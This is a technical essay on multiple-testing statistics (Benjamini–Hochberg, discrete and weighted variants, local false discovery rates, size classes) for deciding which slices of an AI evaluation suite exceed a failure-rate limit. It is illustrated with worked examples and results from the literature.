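Before looking at the results, one can drop any slice that could never produce a small enough p-value. This old remedy reduces *m* and so raises the cutoffs for the remaining slices. Joseph Heyse proposed a more general method in 2011. BH assumes that a sound slice has a 2.8% chance of a p-value at or below 0.028, whatever its size. Heyse's method calculates the actual chance for each slice, averages them across all slices, and compares the average with the BH cutoff.

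In the ten-slice example, F has the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0282. A sound slice of 25 items would need five failures to have a p-value that low, which happens 0.7% of the time. For a sound slice of 400 items, the chance is 1.9%. The average over the ten slices is 1.92%, just within the fourth cutoff of 2%, so Heyse's method flags F as well as A, B and C. For H the average is 3.2%, above the fifth cutoff of 2.5%.

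The method flags F mainly because H, I and J are so small. They are unlikely to cause a false alarm at that cutoff, so the method reallocates their unused share of the permitted error to the other slices. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, note that Heyse's method and BH give identical results when every test has the same set of possible p-values. Heyse's method would therefore flag the same slices as BH if all the slices were the same size and tested against the same limit.

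Counterexamples show that Heyse's method can exceed the FDR target. Döhler and colleagues correct it by dividing each slice's chance by one minus that chance before averaging. They then start from the smallest p-value and stop at the first slice that misses its cutoff. They prove that this version limits the FDR when the slices are independent. F's corrected average is 1.96%, so F is still flagged. Their other version uses the largest *k* that meets its cutoff, as BH does, with a slightly larger correction. This raises F's average to 2.01%, so F is not flagged. Because such a small difference can change the result, evaluators should choose the version before they see the results.

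The gain on real data varies. In a British database of side effects for 2,446 drugs, BH linked 24 drugs to amnesia and the corrected methods linked 27. In a study of 7,421 plant genes with low counts, BH made 2,097 discoveries, the corrected method that looks for the largest *k* made 2,358, and versions that also adapt to the share of true nulls made about 2,450. Döhler and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two groups of 25 subjects, with an event rate of 10% in one group. When the other group's rate was 15% or 25%, no method had useful power. At 40%, the discrete methods did considerably better than BH. Evaluators with 25 prompts per category can therefore expect the discrete methods to help with severe failures but not with moderate ones.

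### The preference for large slices

Because BH uses only the p-values, it is more likely to flag large slices. C and D have the same observed failure rate, but BH flags only C, the larger of the two.

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) reports the same tendency in an IBM tool that searches tabular test data for slices where a model does badly. For each candidate slice, the tool calculates a p-value, the chance that a random draw of the same number of records would contain so few correct predictions. In one example, a model was right on 230 of 300 records overall but only 14 of 21 in one slice, which gave a p-value of 0.19. A slice twice as large with the same accuracy (28 of 42) would have a p-value of about 0.08.

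On a larger dataset, where the model's overall accuracy was about 85%, the tool reported a slice of 8,538 people aged 33 to 64 with 79.7% accuracy. It also reported a slice of 122 people whose capital gains fell within a certain range, with 68.8% accuracy. The age slice had the smaller p-value, about 10⁻¹¹³ compared with 0.000004, although its accuracy was only a third as far below the overall figure.

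Ackerman and colleagues consider this an advantage, because weaknesses in large slices tend to point to more fundamental problems, while those in small slices are more likely to reflect quirks of the data. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to fix as many errors as possible, but less convincing for red-team categories, whose size often reflects how easy the prompts were to write and is a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence that a slice exceeds its limit, so evaluators who want to fix the worst failures first should re-sort the flagged slices by estimated failure rate or severity. The tool used a cutoff of 0.05 for each slice, and its makers left correction for multiple testing to future work.

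### When 100 prompts are worth fewer than 100

All of these p-values assume that a slice with *n* items provides *n* independent pieces of evidence. Often it provides fewer, because evaluators reword the same prompt in several ways or send it to the model several times.

Let *v* be the variance of a single pass/fail result, and suppose that the slice consists of clusters of *c* related items, with a correlation of ρ between any two results in a cluster. The number of failures in a cluster then has a variance of

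*cv* + *c*(*c* − 1)ρ*v* = *cv*[1 + (*c* − 1)ρ].

If the items were independent, the expression would equal *cv*. The factor in square brackets is the correction that Kaur applied to safety suites. Dividing the item count by this factor gives the slice's effective size, which is the number of items when ρ is zero and the number of clusters when ρ is one.

Suppose that the 900 items in slice C are 300 prompts in three wordings each, and that results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. This halves the effective size to 450. C's z-value falls from 2.75 to 1.95 and its p-value rises to about 0.026, so BH no longer flags it. Or suppose that the 100 items in slice F are 20 prompts sent five times each, and that the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Then the ten failures come from two prompts, and two failures out of 20 give a p-value of 0.26 instead of 0.028.

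Ignoring the clusters raises the false positive rate by a larger multiple at the small cutoffs that BH uses. When the factor is 2, a large sound slice at the limit gets a p-value below 0.05 about 12% of the time, a little over twice as often as it should. It gets one below 0.001 about 1.4% of the time, which is 14 times too often. Because the individual p-values are invalid, the FDR guarantee fails even if the slices are independent.

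When a model's answers vary, repeated runs measure its failure rate on each prompt more precisely, but they don't measure how it would do on other prompts of the same kind. The simplest safe approach is to reduce each cluster to one number, such as the share of its runs that failed, and to treat the clusters as the sample. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), an evaluation of models that write code for data analysis, did this when it compared how many tokens (units of text) different prompting methods use. It averaged the differences over all the personas and target models so that each of its 304 queries contributed one value to the test. Such averages aren't pass/fail results, so they need a test designed for averages instead of the binomial test.

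Evaluators can instead estimate ρ and use the formula, which keeps more of the information in the data. However, an estimate of ρ from a few dozen clusters is imprecise, and if it is too low, the p-values will be too small.

### What counts as one family of tests

BH also needs a value for *m*, so evaluators must decide which tests belong to the same family. In their own example, a trial of heart-attack treatments, Benjamini and Hochberg identified four families of hypotheses and applied the procedure only to the one with 15 comparisons of deaths and other events after treatment. The fourth-smallest p-value in that family, 0.0095 for a reduction in deaths, was significant under BH but not under Bonferroni.

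Recent AI evaluations have grouped their tests into families in different ways. Jalal-Kamali put every comparison between models into one family. Comparing 15 pairs of six models on 22 combinations of behaviour and prompt type gave 330 tests, of which 124 remained significant at a 5% false discovery rate target. If the guarantee holds, about six of the 124 may be false. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* made its 252 comparisons between a prompting method and a direct answer the primary family, and declared separate families for its other questions.

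Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran BH separately for each model. They used 100 series of statements, which they call ladders, to test whether a model chooses an outcome more often as the outcome is made steadily more attractive. About 95% of the ladders passed. The false discovery rate applies to each model's list of ladders, so it does not directly limit the share of false discoveries in a combined list for all 16 model configurations.

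Their p-values were also discrete, but for a different reason. They compared each result with 200 random reshufflings of the data, so the p-values came in steps of 0.005. With 100 tests, the first BH cutoff is 0.0005, so only a p-value of zero can meet it. A p-value of zero overstates the evidence, and the standard fix is to count the real data as one of the arrangements, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/201. BH would then flag either no ladders or at least ten, because the cutoffs for shorter lists are below 1/201. The limit probably made little difference in this study because so many ladders passed, but 200 reshufflings would not be enough in an audit with only a few real failures.

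Other evaluations use variants of BH. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 17 types of behaviour as one family and used the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure because many of them were negatively correlated. This left six significant results instead of seven. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version based on e-values, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

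The choice of family can change whether a slice is flagged even when its own data stay the same. Suppose the evaluators add ten slices to the example on which the model is certain to fail. F and H then move down to ranks 14 and 15 of 20, where the cutoffs are 0.035 and 0.0375, and the procedure flags both. If the evaluators instead add 20 slices on which the model does very well, C's cutoff falls to 0.005 and C is no longer flagged. A developer could therefore hide a borderline failure by adding easy slices, and a critic could lengthen the list of flagged slices by adding ones the model is sure to fail. Evaluators can prevent both by fixing the family and the tolerance before they run the model.

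## Whether standardising discards power

If two slices have the same p-value, BH flags both or neither, even if one has 100 items and the other has 2,500. Fu and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because a rule that also considers each slice's standard error can catch more real failures at the same false discovery rate. This argument applies even when there is no tolerance, unlike the objection that rescaling distorts one.

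### Equal z-values, unequal evidence

Standardising makes sound slices of different sizes comparable. If their true failure rates are exactly 5%, a z-value of 3.5 is equally rare in large and small slices, to the extent that the normal approximation is accurate.

After standardising, the z-values of failing slices still depend on slice size. If a slice's true excess is μ, its z-value varies around μ/σ, which grows with the number of items. For a true failure rate of 7%, which is an excess of 2 points, the typical z-value is 0.9 with 100 items and 4.6 with 2,500.

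How strongly a z-value points to failure depends on how often failing slices and sound slices each produce it. Failing slices with 2,500 items produce z-values near 3.5 about 16 times as often as failing slices with 100 items, so such a z-value is much stronger evidence of failure when it comes from the larger slice. A rule that uses only z-values has to treat the two slices alike, although requiring a higher z-value from the smaller one would work better.

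The usual defence of standardising is that dividing by σ leaves the null hypothesis unchanged when there is no tolerance. Fu and colleagues reply that this defence considers only the sound slices, and that dividing by σ does change the distribution of the failing slices.

### The probability that a slice is sound

The two slices differ in their local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a particular slice is sound, given its data and the pattern across all slices. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) describes it as the probability that a finding would be a false discovery if declared a discovery. The ordinary FDR instead describes a whole list of flags. Averaging the local rates of the flagged slices gives the expected share of false flags among them.

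The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of slices that fail. Let *f*₀ be the probability density of the observed score if the slice is sound, and *f*₁ its density if the slice is failing, both for a slice of that size. Then

P(sound | score, σ) = (1 − π)*f*₀ / [(1 − π)*f*₀ + π*f*₁].

Suppose that every sound slice has a true failure rate of exactly 5% and every failing slice exceeds it by the same amount, μ. Writing *d* for μ/σ, the typical z-value of a failing slice, the bell curve gives

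*f*₁/*f*₀ = exp(*zd* − *d*²/2).

This is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the score is if the slice is failing than if it is sound.

Suppose that 10% of slices fail, each by 2 points, and that two slices each have a z-value of 3.5. For the slice with 2,500 items, *d* is 4.59, so the exponent is 3.5 × 4.59 − 4.59²/2, or 5.5, and the likelihood ratio is about 253. Multiplying the prior odds of failure, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives odds of about 28 to 1, so the probability that the slice is sound is 0.03. For the slice with 100 items, *d* is 0.92 and the likelihood ratio is 16. The odds of failure are then less than 2 to 1, and the probability that the slice is sound is 0.36.

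The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, always with a z-value of 3.5.

| Items | Standard error (points) | Observed failure rate | Typical z-value if failing | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.36 | 20.3% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 12.6% | 0.9 | 16 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 1.09 | 8.8% | 1.8 | 114 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.44 | 6.5% | 4.6 | 253 | 0.03 |
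| 40,000 | 0.11 | 5.4% | 18.4 | almost 0 | >0.999 |

The bell curve is only approximate here, and no whole number of failures out of 100 gives a z-value of exactly 3.5. The contrast between the two sizes remains under exact binomial calculations, which put the probability that the slice is sound at 0.42 for 13 failures out of 100 and at 0.05 for 163 out of 2,500.

Other fields have reached similar results. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), which studies how to select the best or worst units from noisy scores, finds that the optimal rule can select a lower-scoring unit over a higher-scoring one because their standard errors differ. In genetics, *Practical Issues in Imputation-Based Association Mapping* points out that a p-value of one in a million implies a different probability of a true association in a sample of 100 people than in a sample of 10,000.

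### Why a very large slice can look sound

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. With 40,000 items, a z-value of 3.5 means an observed failure rate of 5.4%, which is 3.5 standard errors above 5% but about 15 below 7%. If those are the only two possible true rates, 5% is by far the better explanation, although neither fits well. At this z-value, the evidence for failure is strongest with about 1,450 items. Beyond about 5,800 items, the observed rate falls below 6%, halfway between the two possible rates, and the evidence favours soundness.

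Slice A, which has 10,000 items and the highest z-value in the ten-slice example, almost certainly has a true failure rate above 5%. Under these assumptions, however, its probability of being sound is above 0.999, higher than that of slice J, which had no failures in 25 items. A's probability is this high only because the assumptions rule out true rates between 5% and 7%.

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is a more general version of this reversal. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) describes it in particle physics, where researchers look for more events than the known physics predicts. When they compare two fixed predictions, the same p-value can correspond to a likelihood ratio that favours either one, depending on the amount of data. The paper concludes that the p-value cutoff should fall as data accumulate, but that there is no obvious way to do this. Physicists generally keep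 a fixed cutoff.

The next table shows how much the result depends on what the evaluators assume about the slices. The z-value is still 3.5, and 10% of the slices still fail.

| Assumed true failure rates | 100 items | 2,500 items | 40,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound slices exactly 5%, failing slices exactly 7% | 0.36 | 0.03 | >0.999 |
| Sound slices exactly 5%, failing slices spread evenly from 5% to 9% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
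| Sound slices spread evenly from 1% to 5%, failing slices from 5% to 9% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If failures can be any size up to 4 points, the slice with 40,000 items is probably failing, because its true rate could then be 5.4%. But a slice with a z-value of 3.5 would again be more likely sound than failing if it had more than about 480,000 items. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) explains that this reversal happens in the limit whatever distribution one assumes for the real effects. If the p-value stays the same as the sample grows, the evidence against an exact null hypothesis eventually shrinks to nothing.

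The remaining cause is the assumption that every sound slice has a true failure rate of exactly 5%. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the dependence on sample size to giving a single exact value a positive probability. In practice, sound slices have a range of failure rates below the limit. Assuming such a range, as in the last row, removes the reversal and makes the two larger slices equally suspicious.

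That row also supports using the p-value. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, notes that when the true values are spread widely and evenly, the one-sided p-value is the probability that the true value is on the other side of the limit. Here sound slices are nine times as common as failing ones, so the probability that a large slice is sound is about nine times the p-value of 0.0002. Equal z-values are still unequal evidence for the slice with 100 items, which is about 20 times as likely to be sound as the others, but size makes almost no difference among large slices.

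Evaluators who want to ignore a failure rate of 5.4% in a huge slice would do better to set an explicit tolerance. Assuming that no slice has a true failure rate between 5% and 7% has a similar effect on large slices, but it hides the decision inside a statistical model.

### How much power is at stake

Fu and colleagues measure the loss of power in an example where 10% of the null hypotheses are false, each with a true effect of 2, and σ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 4. If the effect is in percentage points above a 5% limit and σ is in the same units, the slices vary from about 1,900 items down to 30, a 64-fold range in size.

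They compare three rules, all with an FDR of exactly 10%. Each is an oracle procedure, meaning the best possible rule of its kind for someone who knew the true distribution of effects. Any difference in power therefore comes from the information each rule uses.

| Information used | Rule for flagging | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided p-value | z at least 3.43 or at most −3.43 | 5.0% |
| z-value | z at least 3.13 | 7.2% |
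| Score and σ | Probability of being sound at most 0.28 | 10.5% |

The gap between the first two rules arises because the first uses a two-sided p-value, which ignores the sign of the z-value, so it also flags slices on which the model does unusually well. In this example none of those flags can be correct, and the rule has to raise its upper cutoff to compensate for them.

Evaluators who want to find failures would use a one-sided test anyway. Flagging every slice with a z-value of at least 3.13 is the same as setting a cutoff on the one-sided p-value, so a one-sided test with the right cutoff closes the first gap. Ordinary BH would close slightly less of it, because with 90% of slices sound it holds the FDR at 9% instead of 10%. The second gap, from 7.2% to 10.5%, is the one that matters for flagging failures.

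That is a relative improvement of nearly half, but the absolute improvement is small. In an audit of 200 such slices, 20 of them failing, the evaluators would find about 2.1 failing slices on average instead of 1.4. Power is low under every rule because most slices are small, with six out of seven having fewer than 475 items.

The average also hides large differences between sizes. With the published cutoff of 0.28, the third rule flags a slice when its z-value is above roughly 1/σ + 1.57σ. The table compares this with the fixed z-value cutoff of 3.13.

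| Items | σ (points) | z-value needed, using score and σ | Power, using z-value only | Power, using score and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 81% | 89% |
| 475 | 1 | 2.6 | 13% | 28% |
| 119 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.4% | almost 0 |

The third rule is more lenient with slices of about 190 items or more and stricter with smaller ones. Fu and colleagues calculate that the leniency adds 3.8% of all failing cases and the strictness loses 0.5%. The rule gains more than it loses because a z-value barely above 3.13 from a tiny slice is weak evidence.

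It also means that the rule will rarely flag the smallest slices. A 30-item slice would be flagged only if the model's observed failure rate reached about 31%. That is reasonable if every failing slice counts the same and the aim is to find as many as possible, but less so for a safety suite whose smallest category covers the gravest harm. The rule finds more failing slices in total partly by ignoring that category.

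### Why no other rule finds more

Fu and colleagues prove that the third rule, which flags every slice whose local false discovery rate is below a suitable cutoff, is the best available in general. Among all rules that use only the scores and standard errors and keep a version of the FDR at or below a target α, it has the largest expected number of correct flags. Rules that use only z-values or p-values belong to this set, so they can at best equal it.

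The proof treats the target as a limit on the expected number of false flags. Flagging a slice adds its local false discovery rate, *T*, to that number and raises the limit by α. Slices with *T* below α therefore leave room to flag slices with *T* above α. With a target of 10%, flagging the slice with 2,500 items and a *T* of 0.03 leaves about 0.07 of room. Flagging the slice with 100 items and a *T* of 0.36 uses up about 0.26, so it takes roughly four slices like the first to offset one like the second.

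Each flag also adds 1 − *T* to the expected number of correct flags. It therefore uses (*T* − α)/(1 − *T*) of the allowance per expected correct flag, a ratio that rises with *T*. The evaluators get the most correct flags by starting with the smallest *T* and continuing until the allowance is used up. The cutoff in the example can be 0.28 when the target is only 10% because the clearest failures have values of *T* far below 10%, which offset the higher values of some doubtful ones.

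The theorem limits the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. The ordinary FDR is the expected value of the ratio of false flags to all flags, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that half of all audits produce a single flag, which is false, and the other half produce 19 correct flags. The marginal FDR is 0.5/10, or 5%, but the ordinary FDR is 50%. The two rates nearly coincide when there are many independent slices, because the number of flags then varies little relative to its average. With only a few dozen slices, the theorem's limit may not hold for the ordinary FDR.

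The theorem also assumes that the scores follow the bell curve, that the slices are independent, and that the evaluators know the share of slices that fail, the distribution of the true excesses and every σ. In Fu and colleagues' model, the size of a failure is unrelated to σ, but the proof doesn't depend on this as long as the evaluators calculate *T* correctly for each slice.

### The loss comes from forgetting the size

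Dividing by σ is not harmful in itself. Anyone who knows a slice's z-value and σ can multiply them to recover the original excess, so the pair (z, σ) holds the same information as the pair (score, σ). Fu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and their best rule is easy to write as a z-value cutoff that changes with σ. Power is lost only when the analyst discards σ after standardising and applies one cutoff to every slice. Keeping the item count next to each z-value or one-sided p-value is enough to prevent this.

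Discarding σ causes a second problem, which Stephens demonstrated in a simulation. Half of the measurements had a standard error of 1 and the other half a standard error of 10, which for slices would mean a hundredfold difference in size. In both halves, half of the true effects were zero and the rest were mostly between −2 and 2, far too small to detect with a standard error of 10. Standard methods estimated higher error rates for the precise measurements when the noisy ones were included, because the noisy half added thousands of uninformative p-values. Stephens's own method, which uses both the estimate and its standard error, avoided the problem.

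If all slices are the same size, σ is constant and the z-value already determines the local false discovery rate, so adding σ gains nothing. The gain grows as slice sizes vary more, which Fu and colleagues confirm in simulations with two values of σ.

The gain can also vanish when slice sizes differ, if failures are larger in smaller slices. Suppose the true excess of a failing slice is always proportional to its standard error. Every failing slice then has the same typical z-value, so equal z-values are equal evidence whatever the slice size. Stephens, following earlier work by Wakefield, calls this assumption the "p-value prior" because it makes ranking by p-values correct. Under it, a failing slice with 100 items would exceed the limit by five times as much as one with 2,500 items, for example by 10 points instead of 2.

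Stephens considers the assumption plausible for some genetic data. Rare gene variants have larger standard errors, and they may also have larger effects, because natural selection keeps harmful variants rare. He finds the assumption less attractive when standard errors differ because sample sizes differ, as is usual with slices. There is no general reason why failures should shrink in exact proportion to the standard error as evaluators add items.

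A weaker link between size and failure is more believable. A benchmark may have few questions on a subject because little has been written about it, and a model may do badly on that subject for the same reason. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) finds a similar pattern in education when it estimates how much schools contribute to their pupils' progress. Middle schools with larger standard errors tend to contribute less, and a test of independence gives a p-value below 0.001.

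If small slices fail more often, small size is evidence of failure. Suppose 25% of slices with 100 items fail, instead of 10%, and the failures are still 2 points in size. The probability that such a slice is sound, given a z-value of 3.5, falls from 0.36 to 0.16. An evaluator who assumed that size and failure were unrelated would be too strict with small slices, and might lose some of the power that using σ was supposed to gain.

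### What the evaluators would have to know

BH keeps its guarantee however common or large the failures are. The rule that uses σ requires the evaluators to know both how common failures are and how large they tend to be, and it can lose its guarantee if they are wrong. If they believe that 30% of slices fail when only 10% do, they will calculate a 0.13 probability that the slice with 100 items is sound, instead of the correct 0.36. Enough errors of this kind would push the FDR above its target.

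*Empirical Bayes Method for Large-Scale Multiple Testing with Heteroscedastic Errors* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods in simulations of 5,000 hypotheses at a time, with an FDR target of 10%. Two existing methods assume that real effects are most common near zero and become rarer as they get larger. When the real effects instead clustered around −3 and 3, both exceeded the target in some settings, and one exceeded it substantially in most. A more flexible method stayed within the target and found more real effects than a method based on p-values. Part of that advantage came from estimating the share of true nulls, which adaptive versions of BH can also do.

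Seo and colleagues also criticise Fu and colleagues for treating σ as known, since researchers usually have to estimate it. This is less of a problem for independent pass/fail items, because the limit and the number of items determine σ for a slice exactly at the limit.

The distribution of failures is harder to know. Fu and colleagues estimate it from the scores, which takes a lot of data. They recommend BH or a similar p-value method for problems with several hundred tests or fewer. Most benchmarks and safety suites have no more slices than that.

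## Treating large and small slices as separate groups

Evaluators with too few slices to estimate how failures are distributed at every size can use a simpler method to account for size, such as sorting the slices into a few size classes or weighting each p-value.

### What a pooled analysis hides

A false discovery rate procedure can be run on all the slices together (a pooled analysis) or on each size class alone (a separate analysis). Efron (2008) showed in *Simultaneous Inference* that pooling can hide strong cases in one class and exaggerate weak ones in another.

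His main example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 locations. With an FDR target of 10%, a pooled BH analysis found 198 locations where the two groups differed, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses found 281 in the front half and none in the back. Nearly all the high z-values came from the front half, so analyzing it separately lowered its cutoff from 3.02 to 2.69. The back half had too few high z-values to produce any findings on its own, and its nine findings in the pooled analysis had depended on the high z-values in the front half.

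The same distortion affects the local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular case is sound. For a class A and a z-value *z*, Efron derives from Bayes' theorem that

fdr_A(*z*) = fdr(*z*) × π_A0(*z*)/π_A(*z*).

Here fdr(*z*) is the pooled rate, π_A0(*z*) is class A's share of the sound cases with z-value *z*, and π_A(*z*) is its share of all cases with that z-value. If π_A0(*z*) is larger than π_A(*z*), the pooled rate is too low for class A.

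Suppose an audit has equal numbers of 100-item and 2,500-item slices, and 10% of each size fail by 2 points. At a z-value of 3.5, the pooled probability that a slice is sound is about 6.3%. Small slices make up half of the sound slices with that z-value but only 8.8% of all slices with it. Multiplying 6.3% by 0.5/0.088 gives a probability of about 36% for a small slice, and the same calculation gives 3% for a large one, so the pooled figure is too low for small slices and too high for large ones.

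Separating the classes doesn't guarantee that the extra findings are real. Efron found that all the z-values in one band of the front half were shifted upwards, not just the highest ones. The scanner may have been biased there, or dyslexia may affect the whole band, but neither would justify singling out the locations with the highest values. When he analysed the band's 1,956 locations separately and compared them with what was typical for the band, none stood out.

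### One ranking for all classes

A separate analysis has to give each class its own FDR target. Using the same target everywhere is simple, but it usually wastes power. Cai and Sun (2009), in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, proposed a procedure that uses the classes only to calculate the probabilities:

1. Calculate each slice's probability of being sound from the distribution of scores in its own class.
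2. Rank all the slices together by this probability, whatever their class.
3. Flag as many slices as possible from the top of the ranking while keeping the average probability among them at or below the target.

The table compares this with a separate analysis for ten imaginary slices and a target of 10%.

| Class | Probabilities of being sound | Separate analysis flags | One ranking flags |
|---|---|---|---|
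| Large | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 | first four | first three |
| Small | 0.08, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 | first one | first three |

The separate analysis flags a large slice with a 30% chance of being sound but leaves out small ones with chances of 15% and 25%. The three clearest failures among the large slices have low enough chances of being sound that the large class still meets its own target when this slice is added. The single ranking flags the two small slices instead of that large one, which raises the total from five flagged slices to six and the expected number of correct flags from 4.5 to 5.4.

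Cai and Sun prove that if the distributions are known, this approach minimizes the expected share of failing cases among those it doesn't flag, for a given limit on the overall FDR. The proof uses the marginal version of both rates. In their simulations, the approach always beat the pooled and separate analyses, neither of which was consistently better than the other.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the distributions, and when Cai and Sun simulated this, each group had at least 1,000 cases. Efron's calculations point to a similar number. An estimated false discovery rate (FDR) has a typical error of about 30% when ten cases lie beyond the cutoff, so if one case in 100 lies beyond it, a group needs about 1,000 cases. Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, tested a version with 20 groups and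 found that its FDR was well above the target when there were 10,000 tests or fewer, or at most 500 per group.

For smaller classes, Efron suggests estimating the pooled rate from all the cases and using the class's own data only to estimate the ratio in his formula. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, 50 of them in the class of interest, the typical error in the logarithm of the class's rate was about 1.6 times that of the pooled rate. Estimating the rate from the 50 cases alone would have made it about ten times as large. The method assumes that sound cases have the same distribution of z-values in every class, which was far from true in a study of schools.

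### Why large schools looked unusual

Cai and Sun applied the three methods to test results from 7,867 California schools to find those where the gap in mathematics success rates between socially advantaged and disadvantaged students was unusually large or small. For each school, they subtracted the typical gap from the school's gap and divided the result by the standard error.

They also estimated the null distribution for each size class, which is the distribution of z-values among schools with nothing unusual about them. In theory, its standard deviation is 1. The last three columns of the table show how many schools each method selected with an FDR target of 10%.

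| Class | Test scores reported | Schools | Standard deviation of null z-values | Pooled | Separate | One ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 120 | 516 | 1.27 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 121 to 900 | 6,514 | 1.54 | 230 | 173 | 195 |
| Large | over 900 | 837 | 3.16 | 249 | 85 | 72 |
| All | | 7,867 | | 486 | 273 | 282 |

The pooled analysis selected the most schools, but it compared every school with the same null distribution, which was too narrow for large schools and too wide for small ones. A z-value of 4.2 is about three standard deviations above the centre of the pooled distribution. By the class estimates, an ordinary large school exceeds that value about 5% of the time and an ordinary small school about 0.01% of the time. Large schools made up 11% of all schools but just over half of those the pooled analysis selected.

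The single ranking selected nine more schools than the separate analysis. It selected more medium schools and fewer large ones, so the gain came from moving part of the permitted error between size classes.

Cai and Sun attribute the excess of large schools to their small standard errors, since each school's difference is divided by its standard error. The standard errors include only chance variation in students' results. Schools also differ in intake, teaching and neighbourhood, and these differences don't shrink as a school grows. If ordinary differences between schools have a standard deviation of τ, and a school's standard error is σ, its null z-value has a standard deviation of √(1 + τ²/σ²), which increases as σ falls.

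Before Cai and Sun published their estimates, Efron discussed the same kind of data in *Rejoinder* (2008). He thought that simple binomial calculations might justify treating the null z-values of all schools alike, and that z-values might increase with school size only for the truly unusual schools. Cai and Sun's estimated standard deviations, which range from 1.27 to 3.16, count against treating the null z-values alike.

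Slices can behave in the same way. Suppose the true failure rates of ordinary slices vary around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The z-values of 100-item slices then have a standard deviation of 1.03, close to the theoretical value of 1. For 10,000-item slices the standard deviation is 2.5, and about one ordinary slice in nine has a z-value above 3. When slices are compared with a model's average, many of the largest are therefore likely to look significantly better or worse than average.

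Estimating the null distribution from the data is appropriate when evaluators want to find slices with unusual failure rates for their size, but it can hide failures when they want to find slices that exceed a fixed limit of 5%. For example, if a model failed 8% of the items in nearly every large slice, 8% would look normal for large slices.

### Weighting the p-values

Weighted BH can account for slice size without any estimate of these distributions. The evaluators give each slice a weight, chosen so that the weights average 1. They then divide each slice's p-value by its weight and run BH on the results. A weight above 1 makes a slice easier to flag, and a weight below 1 makes it harder.

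The next table applies two sets of weights to the exact p-values from the ten-slice example, with the target and the limit both set at 5%. The first set favours small slices, giving 1.6 to the five slices with 100 items or fewer and 0.4 to the other five. The second set gives 2.5 to the three slices with 400 to 900 items and about 0.36 to the other seven.

| Slice | Items | p-value | Weighted p-value, small slices favoured | Weighted p-value, medium slices favoured |
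|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.0011 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 |
| C | 900 | 0.0053 | 0.0133 | 0.0021 |
| D | 400 | 0.0480 | 0.1200 | 0.0192 |
| F | 100 | 0.0282 | 0.0176 | 0.0790 |
| H | 25 | 0.0341 | 0.0213 | 0.0955 |

Unweighted BH flags A, B and C. The weights that favour small slices add F and H, whose weighted p-values meet the fourth and fifth cutoffs of 0.020 and 0.025. The weights that favour medium slices add D instead. Each list is legitimate if the evaluators fixed the weights in advance. If they chose the weights after seeing the p-values, they could produce the list they preferred, and the false discovery rate guarantee would no longer hold.

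The proof that BH limits the FDR needs only a small change. A sound slice with weight *w* is flagged in a list of *r* slices when its p-value is at most *wr*α/*m*, so it contributes *w*α/*m* to the FDR instead of α/*m*. The weights add up to *m*, so the total for all sound slices is at most α. This argument assumes that the slices are independent. According to *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025), the result also holds under a particular form of positive dependence between the tests.

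Good weights can increase power greatly, while bad ones usually reduce it only slightly, as shown in earlier work by Genovese and colleagues that Ignatiadis and Huber (2017) describe in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*. One reason is that the z-value a slice needs changes slowly with its p-value cutoff. Halving a cutoff of 0.005, for example, raises the required z-value only from 2.58 to 2.81. A weight near zero is an exception because it makes a slice almost impossible to flag.

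The weights don't have to be exactly right. *False Discovery Rate Control for Lesion-Symptom Mapping with Heterogeneous data* (2023) reports that an adaptive form of weighted BH gains power as long as the weights are positively correlated with the best ones. Roquain and van de Wiel (2008) proved in *Optimal weighting for false discovery rate control* that their stepwise procedure is more powerful than any weighted BH procedure. Their procedure lets the weights change with the number of flags, because which slices benefit most from a higher weight depends on how strict the cutoff is.

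### Learning the weights from the data

Trying many sets of weights and keeping the one that flags the most slices would break the false discovery rate guarantee, because a sound slice with a low p-value by chance would raise the weight of its own size class. Evaluators who don't know which sizes to favour can instead use independent hypothesis weighting, the method of Ignatiadis and Huber, which prevents this by learning each slice's weight from other slices.

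The software groups the slices by size and also splits them at random into several folds. For each fold, it finds the group weights that would produce the most discoveries in the other folds, using only the p-values from those other folds. It then applies these weights to the held-out fold and rescales them to average 1. Finally, it runs weighted BH on all the slices. If size seems uninformative, the software moves the weights towards 1, so the result is close to ordinary BH.

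Splitting the slices doesn't quite guarantee FDR control with BH. Ignatiadis and Huber give a counterexample and prove that a modified version controls FDR when the tests are independent. This version hides every p-value at or below a chosen limit while learning the weights, and it never flags a slice whose p-value is above that limit.

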